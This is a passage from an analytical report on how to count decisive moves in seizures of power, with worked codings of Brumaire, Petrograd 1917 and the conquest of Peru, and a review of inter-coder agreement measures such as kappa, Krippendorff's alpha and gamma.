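Another way is to start from a measurement. *Episodes of regime transformation* (Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, 2023) uses a yearly index that runs from 0 to 1 to identify long periods of movement towards or away from democracy. A decline starts in the first year in which a country's score falls by at least 0.01, provided the total fall eventually reaches 0.10. It is over once the score stays unchanged for five years, rises by 0.03 or more in a single year, or rises by 0.10 over five years. Its final year is the last one with a fall of at least 0.01 before any of these happened.

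Everyone who applies this rule gets the same dates, but some of the results are odd. If a country's score falls by 0.015 a year, the total passes 0.10 only in the seventh year, and the coder then has to backdate the start by six years. If a country lost 0.009 every year for twenty years, it would lose 0.18 in all, but the rule would never record an episode. The index also measures the condition of the country, not the leader's actions, so it can date an episode but can't identify the moves within it.

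The end of a gradual seizure is just as uncertain. In late 2015, Bermeo cited Venezuela as evidence that backsliding could be reversed, because the opposition had just won a legislative supermajority. Over the next two years, the government stripped the legislature of most of its power. A coder who had ended the observation period at the election would have recorded a failed seizure.

### How the window changes the count

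Choosing a later end for a seizure adds moves and changes what counts as success. Suppose the sixth move in the six-move seizure used earlier to explain swing was capturing the president, and that one coder counts his capture as success. A second coder defines success as holding power for seven days. Suppose also that a party that has captured the president has a 0.45 chance of holding power that long, and that the first six moves affected only the chance of capturing him. Under the second coder's definition, each of those moves has 0.45 times its original swing. She also counts three more moves made during those seven days.

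| Move | Swing if success means capture | Swing if success means seven days in power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 6. Capture the president | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 7. Broadcast to the army | not counted | 0.30 |
| 8. Win over the main garrison | not counted | 0.20 |
| 9. Arrest the prime minister | not counted | 0.05 |

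At a threshold of 0.10, there are three decisive moves under the capture rule and four under the seven-day rule. The seven-day rule adds moves 7 and 8 and drops move 5, although the plotters did the same thing in both versions. If a coder places the point of no return where the chance of success first passes 0.90, it comes after move 5 under the capture rule and after move 8 under the seven-day rule.

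An earlier start, by contrast, can add moves without adding any decisive ones. Suppose the plotters' chance of capturing the president was 0.01 when a colonel first spoke to a friend, and that they recruited eight officers, one at a time, before move 1. The total number of moves rises from six to fourteen. But the recruiting raised the chance by only 0.09 in total, so none of the eight new moves can exceed the threshold unless a setback lowered the chance along the way. A coder who counts necessary moves could instead add all eight, if each officer commanded a unit the plan needed.

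Widening the window can add far more candidate moves when the seizure is gradual. Moving the start of the Turkish window from the 2010 referendum back to the 2002 election would add more than five hundred laws from the first two years alone, and the coder would have to judge whether each one was part of the seizure of power or ordinary legislation.

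## What counts do three well-documented seizures give?

The three seizures of power are very different. In November 1799, Bonaparte and his allies overthrew the French government in two days, with help from inside it. In October 1917, the Bolsheviks, a mass party with a majority in the workers' and soldiers' council of Petrograd, then the capital, took the city within a week. In the conquest of Inca Peru, a small Spanish force captured the most powerful Inca warlord the day after reaching his city, but the fighting went on for forty years.

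One coder made the counts below for this report, as an illustration. They are not a published result, and no second coder has checked them. The chronologies list the entries behind each total so that readers can dispute them.

### The rules, windows and sources

The coder counted in three ways. A reported act is a separate action in the narrative by the seizing party or someone under its orders. A gesture on the way to an act, such as mounting a horse before addressing troops, counts as part of that act. Plans, feelings, waiting and quarrels inside the party don't count.

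A leadership decision is a choice by the leaders that the narrative reports or that a subordinate's act clearly implies, unless a decision already on the list covers it.

A move is decisive if the party would have had less than an even chance of success without it, even after trying its next best option. Several decisions with the same immediate aim count as one decisive move.

The narrow window runs from the first overt act to the capture of the ruler or government, and success means making that capture. The wide window runs from the first agreement or expedition to the end of organised resistance, and success means holding power then.

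For France, the coder used *Napoleon's Rise to Power*, a *History Today* article by Rapport (1998). For Petrograd, the coder used a lecture by Alexander Rabinowitch, a longtime historian of the city's Bolsheviks (Rabinowitch (2010)). For Peru, the coder needed two narratives. *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, by Covey (2019), covers events up to 1533, and *Vilcabamba and the Fall of the Inca Empire*, a chapter by Bauer, Halac-Higashimori and Cantarutti, covers 1536 to 1572.

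### Bonaparte's coup, 18–19 Brumaire

In 1799 a committee of five, the Directory, governed France alongside a legislature with two chambers, the Council of Elders and the Council of Five Hundred. One of the Directors, Emmanuel Sieyès, wanted a stronger executive, but amending the constitution legally would have taken at least nine years. According to Rapport, Sieyès planned to get the Directors to resign, then use troops commanded by Bonaparte to frighten the councils into appointing a commission to write a new constitution.

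| Date | Window | What the plotters did | Acts | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 1799 | Wide | Sieyès brings Bonaparte into the plot; an army contractor advances two million francs | 2 | 1 |
| Night of 8–9 November | Both | Troops take up positions; the plotters summon and brief friendly Elders | 2 | 2 |
| 9 November (18 Brumaire) | Both | The friendly Elders warn of a conspiracy by the radical Jacobins; they propose moving both councils to Saint-Cloud, outside Paris; Sieyès and his ally Roger-Ducos resign as Directors; somebody gives the politician Talleyrand money to bribe a third Director, Barras; Talleyrand visits Barras; Talleyrand keeps the money; General Moreau detains a fourth Director, Gohier | 7 | 3 |
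| 10 November (19 Brumaire), until troops clear the Five Hundred | Both | Bonaparte gathers troops at Saint-Cloud; he bursts in on the Elders and demands action; he answers a heckler; he enters the Five Hundred with soldiers; the soldiers force a way out for him; his brother Lucien tells the guard that deputies with daggers are terrorising the rest; Lucien swears to kill Bonaparte if he proves a traitor; Lucien orders the troops to expel the violent deputies; General Murat gives his own order; grenadiers clear the chamber | 10 | 5 |
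| Later on 10 November and afterwards | Wide | The plotters summon two commissions of deputies; they have them approve a government of three Consuls; Roger-Ducos tells Bonaparte that he should preside; the new government exiles twenty Jacobin legislators; it arrests others; Bonaparte rejects a restoration of the monarchy | 6 | 4 |

The narrow window contains 19 acts and 10 decisions, and the wide one 27 and 15. The coder judged four moves decisive, the last three of which fall inside the narrow window:

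1. Sieyès recruited a popular general.
2. The plotters got the councils moved to Saint-Cloud, with Bonaparte in charge of their safety.
3. They broke up the Directory by resigning themselves and pressing Barras to follow.
4. Lucien turned the guard against the deputies and ordered the troops in.

The first judgement is open to challenge because Bonaparte was not the only candidate. Sieyès had preferred General Joubert, who died in battle that August, and had sounded out Moreau in early October. Moreau was reluctant then, but he helped on the day of the coup by holding Gohier prisoner. If Moreau would eventually have led the coup, recruiting Bonaparte was not decisive. Napoleon & Empire's *18 Brumaire Year VIII (November 9, 1799)*, a page on a history website, also notes that the delay caused by moving the councils gave opponents time to regroup.

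The narrow window could also have closed a day earlier. Once three of the five Directors had resigned, the Directory lacked the three members it needed to act, and Rapport describes France as effectively without a government. Stopping there would give 9 acts, 5 decisions and 2 decisive moves, and would leave out everything at Saint-Cloud. The coder continued to the next day because the Five Hundred were still sitting and were challenging the legality of Barras's resignation.

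Talleyrand's visit to Barras shows how the three counting rules differ. Barras could see troops in the gardens from his office and signed his resignation without a bribe, so Talleyrand kept the bribe money. Keeping the money adds one to the count of reported acts, just as clearing the chamber does, but adds nothing to the other two counts.

Bonaparte's speech to the Elders at Saint-Cloud is harder to code. He lost patience with their deliberations, marched in with grenadiers and told them that the Republic had no government. When a deputy asked about the constitution, he replied that the deputies had destroyed it themselves. Napoleon & Empire calls the speech "at best maladroit and at worst incoherent". He then went to the Five Hundred, where deputies jostled him and some demanded that the chamber outlaw him. The speech was an act and a decision, but the coder did not count it as decisive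 because it probably lowered the coup's chance of success.

The blunder may still have helped Bonaparte personally. According to Rapport, the parliamentary manoeuvre became a military coup when Bonaparte entered the Elders' chamber. Soldiers then had to rescue the plot, so leadership passed from Sieyès to Bonaparte, who became First Consul in December. A coder who defined the seizing party as Bonaparte alone, and success as his supremacy, might therefore count the blunder among the decisive moves.

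Lucien's part is much less doubtful. World History Commons' teaching page *Day of Saint-Cloud* supports Rapport's view that Bonaparte needed his brother to rally the troops. As president of the Five Hundred, Lucien could present an attack on the chamber as a rescue of its majority, which no general could have done. The coder listed him as a leader that day. Without him, the number of decisions would fall to 8 in the narrow window and 13 in the wide one. His appeal to the guard and his order to the troops had the same aim, so they count as one decisive move, although another coder could reasonably record two.

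Rapport calls the clearing of the chamber "decisive action", but he gives more weight to the Directory's failings than to Bonaparte's ambition or skill. He thinks the coup of September 1797 foreshadowed the Directory's end. After royalists did well in elections, the Republican Directors used troops to remove two colleagues and more than fifty right-wing deputies, which showed that the regime would not accept electoral defeat and depended on the army. On that reading, the regime itself caused much of the swing, 26 months before the plotters moved against it.

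### The Bolsheviks in Petrograd, October 1917

After the tsar fell in February 1917, a Provisional Government shared power in the capital with the soviets, which were elected councils of workers and soldiers. Alexander Kerensky was leading the government by October. The Bolsheviks won a majority in the Petrograd Soviet in early autumn. A national congress of soviets was due to open on 25 October, and most of its delegates were ready to vote for a purely socialist government. These dates follow the old Russian calendar, which was thirteen days behind the modern one.

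The table follows Rabinowitch's account.

| Date | Window | What the Bolsheviks did | Acts | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October | Wide | Lenin argues for an immediate uprising; the party's Central Committee votes for one by 10 to 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 11–20 October | Wide | Petrograd leaders hold conferences on whether they can start one, and choose instead to work through the soviets and present every step as defence | 1 | 1 |
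| 21–23 October | Both | The leaders attack the government in the press and at rallies; the Military Revolutionary Committee (MRC), a body of the Petrograd Soviet under Bolshevik control, takes over most army units in the city | 2 | 2 |
| 24 October | Both | The MRC takes countermeasures after Kerensky tries to curb the left | 1 | 1 |
| 25 October and the following night | Both | Lenin intervenes before dawn; the Bolsheviks begin open military operations; they arrest the ministers in the Winter Palace | 3 | 1 |
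| Afterwards | Wide | They form a purely Bolshevik cabinet under Lenin | 1 | 1 |

The narrow window has 6 acts and 4 decisions, and the wide one has 10 and 7. These numbers are low mainly because Rabinowitch summarises the events of 24 October as "decisive countermeasures", whereas Rapport gives details such as Lucien's sword. Workers' Liberty (2017), a socialist publication, reports that Red Guards, the Bolsheviks' armed workers, and sympathetic soldiers took control of the bridges and occupied railway stations. Siegelbaum, in *Bolsheviks Seize Power*, adds that the cruiser *Aurora* fired blank shells, that Red Guards stormed the palace, that the congress learned that the Bolsheviks had taken power, and that Trotsky told the delegates who walked out to join "the rubbish heap of history". Replacing Rabinowitch's summaries with these details gives the narrow window 10 acts.

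The coder judged four moves decisive. The second and third count in both windows, and the other two only in the wide one:

1. The Petrograd leaders chose to act through the soviets and in the name of defence.
2. The MRC took command of the garrison.
3. The MRC defeated Kerensky's attempt to curb the left on 24 October.
4. Lenin insisted on overthrowing the government before the congress could choose a new one.

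This list omits the vote of 10 October, although it is the obvious candidate for the first agreement. Rabinowitch writes that little came of it at first, because local leaders found that the party was unprepared and that workers and soldiers would not rise before the congress met. Some of the party's most important decisions were refusals. In mid-September, the Central Committee ignored Lenin's demand for an immediate seizure of power. Rabinowitch believes that an attempt then would have ended in a worse defeat than the Bolsheviks suffered in July. If we used a wide window starting in September, that refusal would be a candidate for a fifth decisive move.

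The storming of the Winter Palace had very little effect on whether the government fell. According to Rabinowitch, the ministers were "isolated and utterly helpless" inside the palace before Lenin's direct assault began. The storming may seem more important than it was partly because of how the new state commemorated it. For the third anniversary, in 1920, the director Nikolai Evreinov restaged it as a mass spectacle with 125 ballet dancers, 100 circus performers and 1,750 extras.

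Rabinowitch thinks a coalition of socialist parties was all but certain when the delegates arrived for the congress. The military operations of 25 October destroyed the parties' willingness to cooperate, and even the Bolsheviks' closest allies at first refused to join the government. The coder therefore counted Lenin's decision to strike before the congress as decisive for Bolshevik rule but not for the fall of the Provisional Government. Capturing the palace completed the strike, but the walkout would probably have happened even if the ministers had held out for another day.

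Historians have disagreed for a century about what decided the outcome. Rabinowitch's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (Jacobin, 2017) describes the two main traditions. Soviet historians saw a popular armed uprising that Lenin directed brilliantly. Western historians tended to credit the government's softness towards the radical left, an accident of history or, most often, a well-executed military coup by a small conspiracy. Tabor's centenary essay names Robert Daniels and Richard Pipes among the historians who call it a coup. A coder who follows the coup account will look for the decisive moves in the last two days. Rabinowitch puts much more weight on the preceding weeks, when the party gained control of the soldiers without appearing to attack anybody.

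Marx's Theory of Revolutions (2020), a blog that summarises Trotsky's history of the revolution, puts the decisive development earlier still, at a conference on 18 October, three days before the narrow window opens. There the garrison's units agreed almost unanimously to ignore orders that the Petrograd Soviet had not countersigned. The soldiers' representatives who agreed were not necessarily Bolsheviks, so a coder would have to decide whether their promise was a move by the party or a success produced by its earlier moves.

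The sources also disagree about Kerensky's part. Siegelbaum calls his decision to shut down the Bolsheviks' printing press "the impetus for the uprising". Workers' Liberty argues that the rising was not a response to him, because the MRC already planned to disperse the government's advisory assembly, surround the Winter Palace and arrest the ministers. Rabinowitch takes a middle position, that Lenin's assault became feasible only after the Bolsheviks' defensive strategy, Kerensky's aggressive reaction and the MRC's response to it. If Kerensky's raid was a blunder that made the seizure possible, part of the swing came from his move rather than a Bolshevik one. On the question of planning, the disagreement is about whether the Bolsheviks were following a prepared sequence on 24 October or reacting to an opportunity.

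### The Spanish in Peru, 1532 to 1572

Pizarro reached Cajamarca in November 1532, just after Atahuallpa's commanders won a civil war against his brother Huascar. The coder defined the seizing party as Pizarro's expedition and the colonial government that grew out of it. The party's leaders were Pizarro and his partner Almagro, and later the Crown's senior officials in Peru.

| Date | Window | What the Spaniards did | Acts | Decisions |
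|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1529 to November 1532 | Wide | Pizarro obtains a royal contract; he sails from Spain without permission; he recruits men in Panama; he leaves for Peru; he marches inland to find Atahuallpa; his men plunder and kill on the way; he exchanges messages with Atahuallpa | 7 | 5 |
| 15 November 1532 | Both | Pizarro sends horsemen to Atahuallpa's camp; they present gifts and an offer to fight for him; others place artillery in the plaza; they hide mounted men around it | 4 | 2 |
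| 16 November 1532 | Both | Gunners report the Inca approach; the Spaniards send out a friar, Valverde; Valverde speaks about Christianity; Pizarro gives the signal; the guns fire; horsemen attack; soldiers cut down Atahuallpa's litter-bearers; Pizarro seizes him | 8 | 3 |
| November 1532 to 1533 | Wide | They massacre those left in the plaza; agree a ransom; let Atahuallpa hold court; accuse him of conspiracy; try him; execute him; choose a new Inca; seek allies among other claimants; occupy Cuzco, the capital, with help from the Inca prince Manco | 9 | 6 |
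| 1537 to 1539 | Wide | Almagro orders a raid on Vilcabamba, the mountain region where Manco has taken refuge after rebelling; the raiders rebuild a bridge; ride to the town of Vitcos; capture a son and two daughters of Manco; carry off gold and silver; send the son to live in Cuzco; another force advances near Oncoy and loses a battle; the Spaniards found the town of Huamanga; Gonzalo Pizarro leads a second raid; his men fight at Huayna Pucará; they capture Manco's wife; Francisco Pizarro has her killed | 12 | 4 |
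| Mid-1540s to 1557 | Wide | Officials negotiate with Manco's son Sayri Tupac; sign a treaty; give him a rich estate; baptise him and his wife, who was also his sister; permit their marriage | 5 | 2 |
| 1560 to 1566 | Wide | Officials send envoys to his brother Titu Cusi; appoint a caretaker for the estate; send the royal treasurer to negotiate; send Rodríguez de Figueroa; agree an outline settlement; sign the Treaty of Acobamba; install Figueroa as overseer | 7 | 5 |
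| Up to September 1572 | Wide | Viceroy Toledo sends men to Vilcabamba; sends a second envoy; orders an invasion; troops cross the Urubamba river; take Vitcos; join a second column; storm the town of Vilcabamba; plant a flag; their commander reports to Toledo; Toledo makes him governor; he announces this; search parties go out; they capture most of the court; capture an uncle of Tupac Amaru, the last Inca; capture Tupac Amaru; found a town; take the prisoners to Cuzco; kill several leaders; try Tupac Amaru; behead him | 20 | 7 |

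The narrow window has 12 acts and 5 decisions, and the wide one has 72 acts and 34 decisions. The occupation of the Inca capital has one entry and the campaign of 1572 has twenty, because Covey's narrative focuses on Cajamarca and the one by Bauer and his co-authors focuses on Vilcabamba.

The coder left out the missionaries who entered Vilcabamba after the treaty, since Titu Cusi had invited them and no official had ordered them in. Counting their acts, which included burning an important shrine, would add about ten to the total. The coder also left out the murder of Manco in 1544 or 1545. He had sheltered Spaniards who had fought on the losing side of a revolt, and they stabbed him, hoping to win favour with the authorities. The killing removed the main enemy leader, but nobody in charge had asked for it, and his sons continued the resistance.

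The coder judged four moves decisive, and the first two count in both windows:

1. Pizarro made a friendly approach that brought Atahuallpa into Cajamarca without his veteran troops.
2. The Spaniards ambushed and captured him there.
3. They allied themselves with Atahuallpa's rivals in the Inca nobility, whose help got them into Cuzco.
4. Toledo invaded Vilcabamba in 1572.

The capture was decisive in the narrow window almost by definition, because success there means capturing the ruler. Its importance for the whole conquest is much more doubtful. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond calls it decisive, but he writes in the same passage that superior weapons would have assured a Spanish victory "in any case" (reproduced in Dynasty Rankings, a fantasy-football blog, 2008). If so, the capture fails the test used here, and Diamond seems to mean only that it made the conquest faster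 or easier.

Covey rejects even that picture. He argues that Cajamarca was a trap rather than a battle, since the Spaniards feigned diplomacy to capture a man whose attendants were unarmed. He also thinks the Spaniards present knew they had not conquered an empire. They were following a familiar practice of holding noble prisoners for ransom, which other Spanish forces had used against the king of France in 1525 and the pope in 1527. Covey contrasts Diamond with William Prescott and John Hemming, who treated the capture as an important moment in a long conquest.

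The coder nevertheless kept the ambush on the wide list. Pizarro had 168 men, and Diamond puts the Inca army nearby at 80,000. If the Spaniards had met that army in the open or tried to retreat from it, they would probably have died. Other Spaniards would very likely have invaded Peru later, so a coder who defined the party as the Spanish Crown could remove both Cajamarca moves and leave only two moves.

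Covey also undermines the narrow window by pointing out that Atahuallpa was not the legitimate Inca. Pizarro had learned before he reached Cajamarca that Huascar was the acknowledged ruler, and Atahuallpa's men murdered Huascar before the Spaniards could meet him. If the window has to close with the capture of the recognised ruler, it can't close at Cajamarca. It might close with the occupation of Cuzco or, if the ruler is whoever the resistance recognised as Inca, with Tupac Amaru's capture in 1572.

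The aftermath supports Covey on one point, since taking a ruler did not end the war. World History Encyclopedia describes Kim MacQuarrie's *The Last Days of the Incas* as covering the fall of Cuzco within about a year and then a guerrilla war of 36 years. But the war was not continuous. Bauer and his co-authors report only sporadic contact in the five years after the raid of 1539, and Titu Cusi formally accepted Spanish rule by treaty in 1566. The final invasion came after he had died and Inca loyalists had killed one of Toledo's envoys. A coder who took the treaty as the end of organised resistance would drop the invasion from the list and twenty acts from the total.

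The most serious omission is probably the siege of Cuzco, which Manco began in 1536. Neither narrative describes how the Spaniards survived it. In *History Of The Conquest Of Peru*, Prescott calls their recovery of the citadel above the city "an enterprise of danger". Losing Cuzco might well have ended Spanish control of the highlands, so a coder working from Prescott could reasonably add a fifth decisive move.

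### The eighteen counts

| Case | Acts, narrow | Acts, wide | Decisions, narrow | Decisions, wide | Decisive moves, narrow | Decisive moves, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brumaire | 19 | 27 | 10 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Petrograd | 6 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Peru | 12 | 72 | 5 | 34 | 2 | 4 |

The count runs from 3 to 27 for Brumaire (ninefold), from 2 to 10 for Petrograd (fivefold), and from 2 to 72 for Peru (36-fold). One coder made all these counts, using the same narratives each time. Two coders using different sources would probably differ more.

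The agreement in the last column is fragile. Merging decisions with the same aim keeps every list short, and changing a single judgement breaks the tie. Adding the citadel would give Peru the highest count, treating Moreau as an adequate substitute for Bonaparte would give Brumaire the lowest, and starting the Petrograd window in September could give Petrograd the highest.

No strict ranking of the three cases holds in every column. Brumaire has more acts and decisions than Peru in the narrow window and far fewer in the wide one. The only ordering that holds throughout is that Petrograd never has more moves than either of the other two, though it ties with Peru once and with both once. Even that depends on the choice of narrative. The two extra accounts raised Petrograd's narrow count from 6 acts to 10, compared with 12 for Peru, and a book that followed the events of 24 and 25 October hour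 by hour would almost certainly raise it above the counts for both other cases.

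## How closely do people agree when they divide events into units?

Nobody appears to have tested how closely two coders would agree on the moves in a seizure of power such as Brumaire, but researchers have run similar tests with films, stories and international crises. Comparing their results requires a measure of agreement that works even when two coders record different numbers of units.

### Why ordinary measures miss the problem

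Most measures of agreement start from a fixed list of items. Suppose two coders receive the twelve statements about the railway station, and each marks four of them as decisive. They choose three of the same statements and differ on the fourth, so they agree about 10 of the 12 statements, or 83%. But two coders who each marked four at random would agree about 56% of the statements on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

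kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.833 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The calculation works only because somebody had already divided the episode into twelve statements. If the coders each divide it themselves, they have no common list to compare. Calculating kappa only for the moves that both coders recorded would discard every disagreement about whether something was a move, or where one move stopped and the next began.

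Harold Guetzkow proposed a measure for the division itself in 1950. It is the difference between the two coders' totals divided by their sum:

U = (larger total − smaller total) / (larger total + smaller total)

U measures disagreement, so 0 is the best score. Suppose one coder lists 8 moves, another lists 12, and 5 moves appear on both lists. U is 4/20, or 0.20, which sounds fairly good even though only a third of the 15 different moves appear on both lists. U would still be 0.20 if the lists had nothing in common, or if the longer list contained all 8 moves on the shorter one. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, objects that Guetzkow's U leaves open what the coders counted.

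Somebody also has to decide that 5 of the moves are the same. For *EVENT5Ws* (2026), a dataset of events in Indian news reports, three students recorded the main event in each report. When two of them described the same event in different words, a test for identical wording gave them a score of zero. The researchers therefore used software to estimate how similar the descriptions were in meaning, and counted similar ones as matches. In the example of 8 and 12 moves, with a more generous rule, there might be 7 matches instead of 5. The share of moves on both lists would then rise from 33% to 54%, although the lists themselves had not changed.

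### Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing

Krippendorff avoids matching descriptions by comparing the stretches of text that coders mark. The version of his measure that suits a count of moves works as follows when the coders only mark moves and don't classify them:

1. Treat the text as a line and measure it in small units, such as words.
2. Have each coder independently mark every stretch that describes a move.
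3. For each pair of overlapping stretches, one from each coder, count the words that belong to one but not the other. If a coder marks a stretch where the other marked nothing, count twice its length.
4. Average these differences to get the observed disagreement.
5. Take every possible pair of marked stretches, whoever marked them. Slide one past the other through each position in which they overlap, plus one in which they don't, and average the differences. This is the disagreement expected by chance.
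6. Calculate alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

An alpha of 1 means that the coders marked exactly the same stretches, and 0 means that they did no better than chance. If the coders also classify the moves, for example as threats or attacks, and their classifications differ, step 3 also counts some or all of the overlapping words.

Three small invented cases illustrate how alpha differs from Guetzkow's U.

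| Words marked by the first coder | Words marked by the second coder | Guetzkow's U | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 and 21–30 | 1–10 and 23–32 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1–10 and 21–30 | 1–10 and 41–50 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 1–20 | 1–10 and 11–20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the first two cases, both coders report two moves, so U is perfect. Alpha distinguishes a small disagreement about where the second move begins from a complete disagreement about which event it was. It falls below zero in the second case because missing a move entirely counts as worse than the average random overlap. In the third case, the coders mark the same twenty words but disagree on whether they contain one move or two, the question that matters most for counting.

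Krippendorff also offers a related measure, which adds up the lengths of text that coders treated in the same way. It is useful for finding how much of a newspaper covers politics, but it can't detect the disagreement in the third case, because both coders marked the same twenty words. Two coders could therefore score high on this measure even if one counted twice as many moves as the other.

Designing these measures has proved difficult. Krippendorff published a simpler version of alpha in the first printing of his textbook's third edition, but withdrew it after a group at the University of Caen, including Yann Mathet, found that it was insensitive to some disagreements.

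Krippendorff also warns against getting good agreement by choosing units that are easy to find. Everyone would agree on how to divide a radio discussion into 30-second intervals, but the intervals might separate a question from its answer. Similarly, coders could divide the conquest of Peru into calendar months with perfect agreement, but the number of months would measure only elapsed time.

### Gamma and the matching of whole moves

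Mathet, Antoine Widlöcher and Jean-Philippe Métivier introduced another measure, gamma, in 2015 to compare whole units instead of the lengths of text they occupy. Mathet explains why in *The Agreement Measure γcat*, using the example of two coders looking for references to people in an article about Barack Obama. They agree about the four-word phrase "Barack Hussein Obama II" and disagree about the single word "Obama". They agree on half if each phrase counts equally but on 80% if each word does, although both phrases refer to the same man. Similarly, a historian may give a skirmish three pages and an order one line. Alpha gives the skirmish more weight, whereas gamma can count them equally.

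To calculate gamma, a program first matches one coder's moves with the other's. It scores each possible pair by how far apart the moves are in the text and how differently the coders classified them. It then looks for the set of matches with the lowest total score, leaving a move unmatched if the other coder has nothing suitable. Mathet describes each match as a bet that the two coders meant the same thing. The total score for the best set is the observed disorder. To estimate the disorder expected by chance, the program randomly shuffles the coders' moves many times and repeats the matching. Gamma is then 1 − (observed disorder / expected disorder), which has the same form as the formula for alpha.

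Gamma also allows units to overlap or sit inside one another. A coder could mark "lock the gate" as a move within "take the station", and military operations are often nested this way. The result depends on how heavily the researcher weights position against classification, so she has to report that choice too.

Gamma can be low because coders disagreed about what the moves were or about how to classify them, so Mathet added a second measure, gamma-cat, for classification alone. If one coder finds 100 units and the other finds only 50 of them but classifies all 50 the same way, gamma-cat is 1. A researcher who reported only gamma-cat for decisive moves could claim perfect agreement even though one coder found twice as many as the other.

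### Watching a film and pressing a button

Psychologists have studied how people divide events since at least 1973, when Darren Newtson asked participants to watch a film of someone's behaviour and press a button whenever one meaningful unit ended and another began. Experimenters usually give very little guidance about what counts as a unit, but viewers still tend to press at similar moments, often when the action or the location changes.

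People also divide the same film differently depending on whether the experimenter asks for the smallest or the largest meaningful units. In research by Jeffrey Zacks and others, the small units tend to fit inside the large ones, as grinding beans and pouring water fit inside making coffee. If coders of historical events behaved the same way, one who recorded three moves and another who recorded nine might still agree about where the three largest moves begin and end. A researcher could then recover the shorter list from the longer one, even though the counts differ.

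In a study published in 2022, psychologists at Cornell University tested how many viewers are needed for a reliable result. In the laboratory, 64 people divided excerpts of just under ten minutes from two commercial films. Another 72 people online divided four videos of about four and a half to six minutes, showing someone doing laundry, making coffee, washing dishes or making a bed. Everyone divided each video twice, once into small units and once into large ones.

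The experimenters first showed each participant a practice video, repeating it until the number of presses fell within a target range. For the 90-second practice clip in the laboratory, the range was 3 to 8 presses for large units and 15 to 36 for small ones. The targets came partly from the average unit lengths reported in earlier experiments. Changing one word in the instructions therefore changed the acceptable count about fivefold. Because of this training, we can't learn from the study how much the counts would have varied if people had chosen their own level of detail.

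The psychologists then drew random groups of 2 to 32 people from their data, a thousand times for each size. They compared each group's agreement with that of imaginary viewers who pressed just as often but at random times. One measure, an agreement index that Zacks and colleagues used in 2006, compares each person's presses, second by second, with everyone else's on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, real viewers in the laboratory scored about 0.12 higher than random ones for large units and 0.10 higher for small ones. Online, the gaps were about 0.19 and 0.16.

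These gaps show that people do not divide films arbitrarily, but results from a single small group can be misleading. One study needed six to eight people for the agreement index to reliably distinguish viewers from random presses, and the index levelled off at about 14 people in the laboratory and 18 online. Another measure, the average distance between the boundaries that two separate groups identified, sometimes needed 18 people to make this distinction. The most popular boundaries could shift by several seconds between very small groups.

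Historical coding projects often use two or three coders. The Cornell figures suggest that agreement between two coders is weak evidence that a third would agree, although they do not translate directly, because reading a history is different from watching somebody make a bed, and a codebook gives coders much more guidance than the viewers had. The agreement index adjusts for the highest and lowest scores possible given how many times each person pressed, so it mainly measures whether people pressed at the right moments, and people with quite different totals can still score well.

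### Coding manifestos and international crises

Political scientists faced the unitizing problem when they coded party manifestos. The Manifesto Project asks its coders to divide each text into "quasi-sentences", which are sentences or parts of sentences that make a separate point. Däubler and colleagues argued in 2012 that these units depend too much on the individual coder. They found that using ordinary sentences, which anybody can identify from the punctuation, led to much the same description of a party's policies. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit, also in 2012, found that trained coders made serious errors in a later step, when they sorted quasi-sentences into policy categories.

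Ordinary sentences are less helpful for counting moves, because a historian can describe three actions in one sentence or spread one over a paragraph. Conflict researchers usually count events instead. Schrodt (2012) defines an event as a discrete incident that happens at a single time, usually a particular day, and involves a particular set of actors. He distinguishes it from an episode, such as a war or a crisis, which is made up of many events. By these definitions, Pizarro's ambush was an event and the conquest of Peru was an episode, but the siege of Cuzco is harder to place.

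The ICBe dataset of events in international crises is the closest match to counting moves in a seizure of power. *Introducing ICBe* (Douglass, Scherer and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset, which covers 471 crises from 1918 to 2017. Its source texts are unusually suitable because a small number of scholars wrote all the narratives to a common standard of style and detail, which avoids most of the unevenness that distorted the count for Peru.

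Coders read the whole narrative of a crisis, then decided whether each sentence contained zero, one, two or three events. They recorded whether each event was something thought, said or done, who took part, whether they used arms, and whether the event made relations more or less hostile. One event could contain another, as when the United States offered to remove its missiles from Turkey if the Soviet Union removed its own from Cuba. Two experts and two novices usually coded each crisis, and another expert dealt with sentences on which they disagreed a lot.

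For each label that a coder applied, Douglass and colleagues calculated the percentage of the other coders who applied the same label.

| Group or question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Novices | 31% |
| Experts | 65% |
| After the procedure for merging codings | 73% |
| Broad questions with few possible answers | 75–80% |
| Detailed questions with many possible answers | 50–60% |

These figures don't correct for chance agreement, which is higher on the broad questions. Two coders who guessed whether an event was armed or unarmed would agree half the time. The figures also don't measure agreement about how to divide a crisis, because it was already divided into sentences, each containing at most three events. Coders who had to find the moves in a free-flowing account would probably agree less.

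Coders had little confidence in their answers for 20% of the sentences. In 45% of those cases, the event didn't fit the available categories, and in another 46% the narrative was confusing or left out something they needed. Some coders applied many labels where others looked for the single best one. Some disagreements were mainly about wording, since a threat to attack unless the other side withdraws is also a promise not to attack if it does. A longer codebook could reduce the mismatches and the differences in labeling style, but it couldn't supply information missing from the narrative.

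The procedure for merging the codings determines how many events end up in the dataset. Douglass and colleagues describe it as requiring the support of at least one expert and a majority of either the experts or the novices, but the published algorithm accepts a label if at least half of the experts voted for it. Read literally, this rule accepts a label that one of two experts chose even if everybody else disagreed, so the merged record is closer to everything that any expert noticed than to what the experts agreed on. The final dataset has 18,783 events, or about 40 for each crisis.

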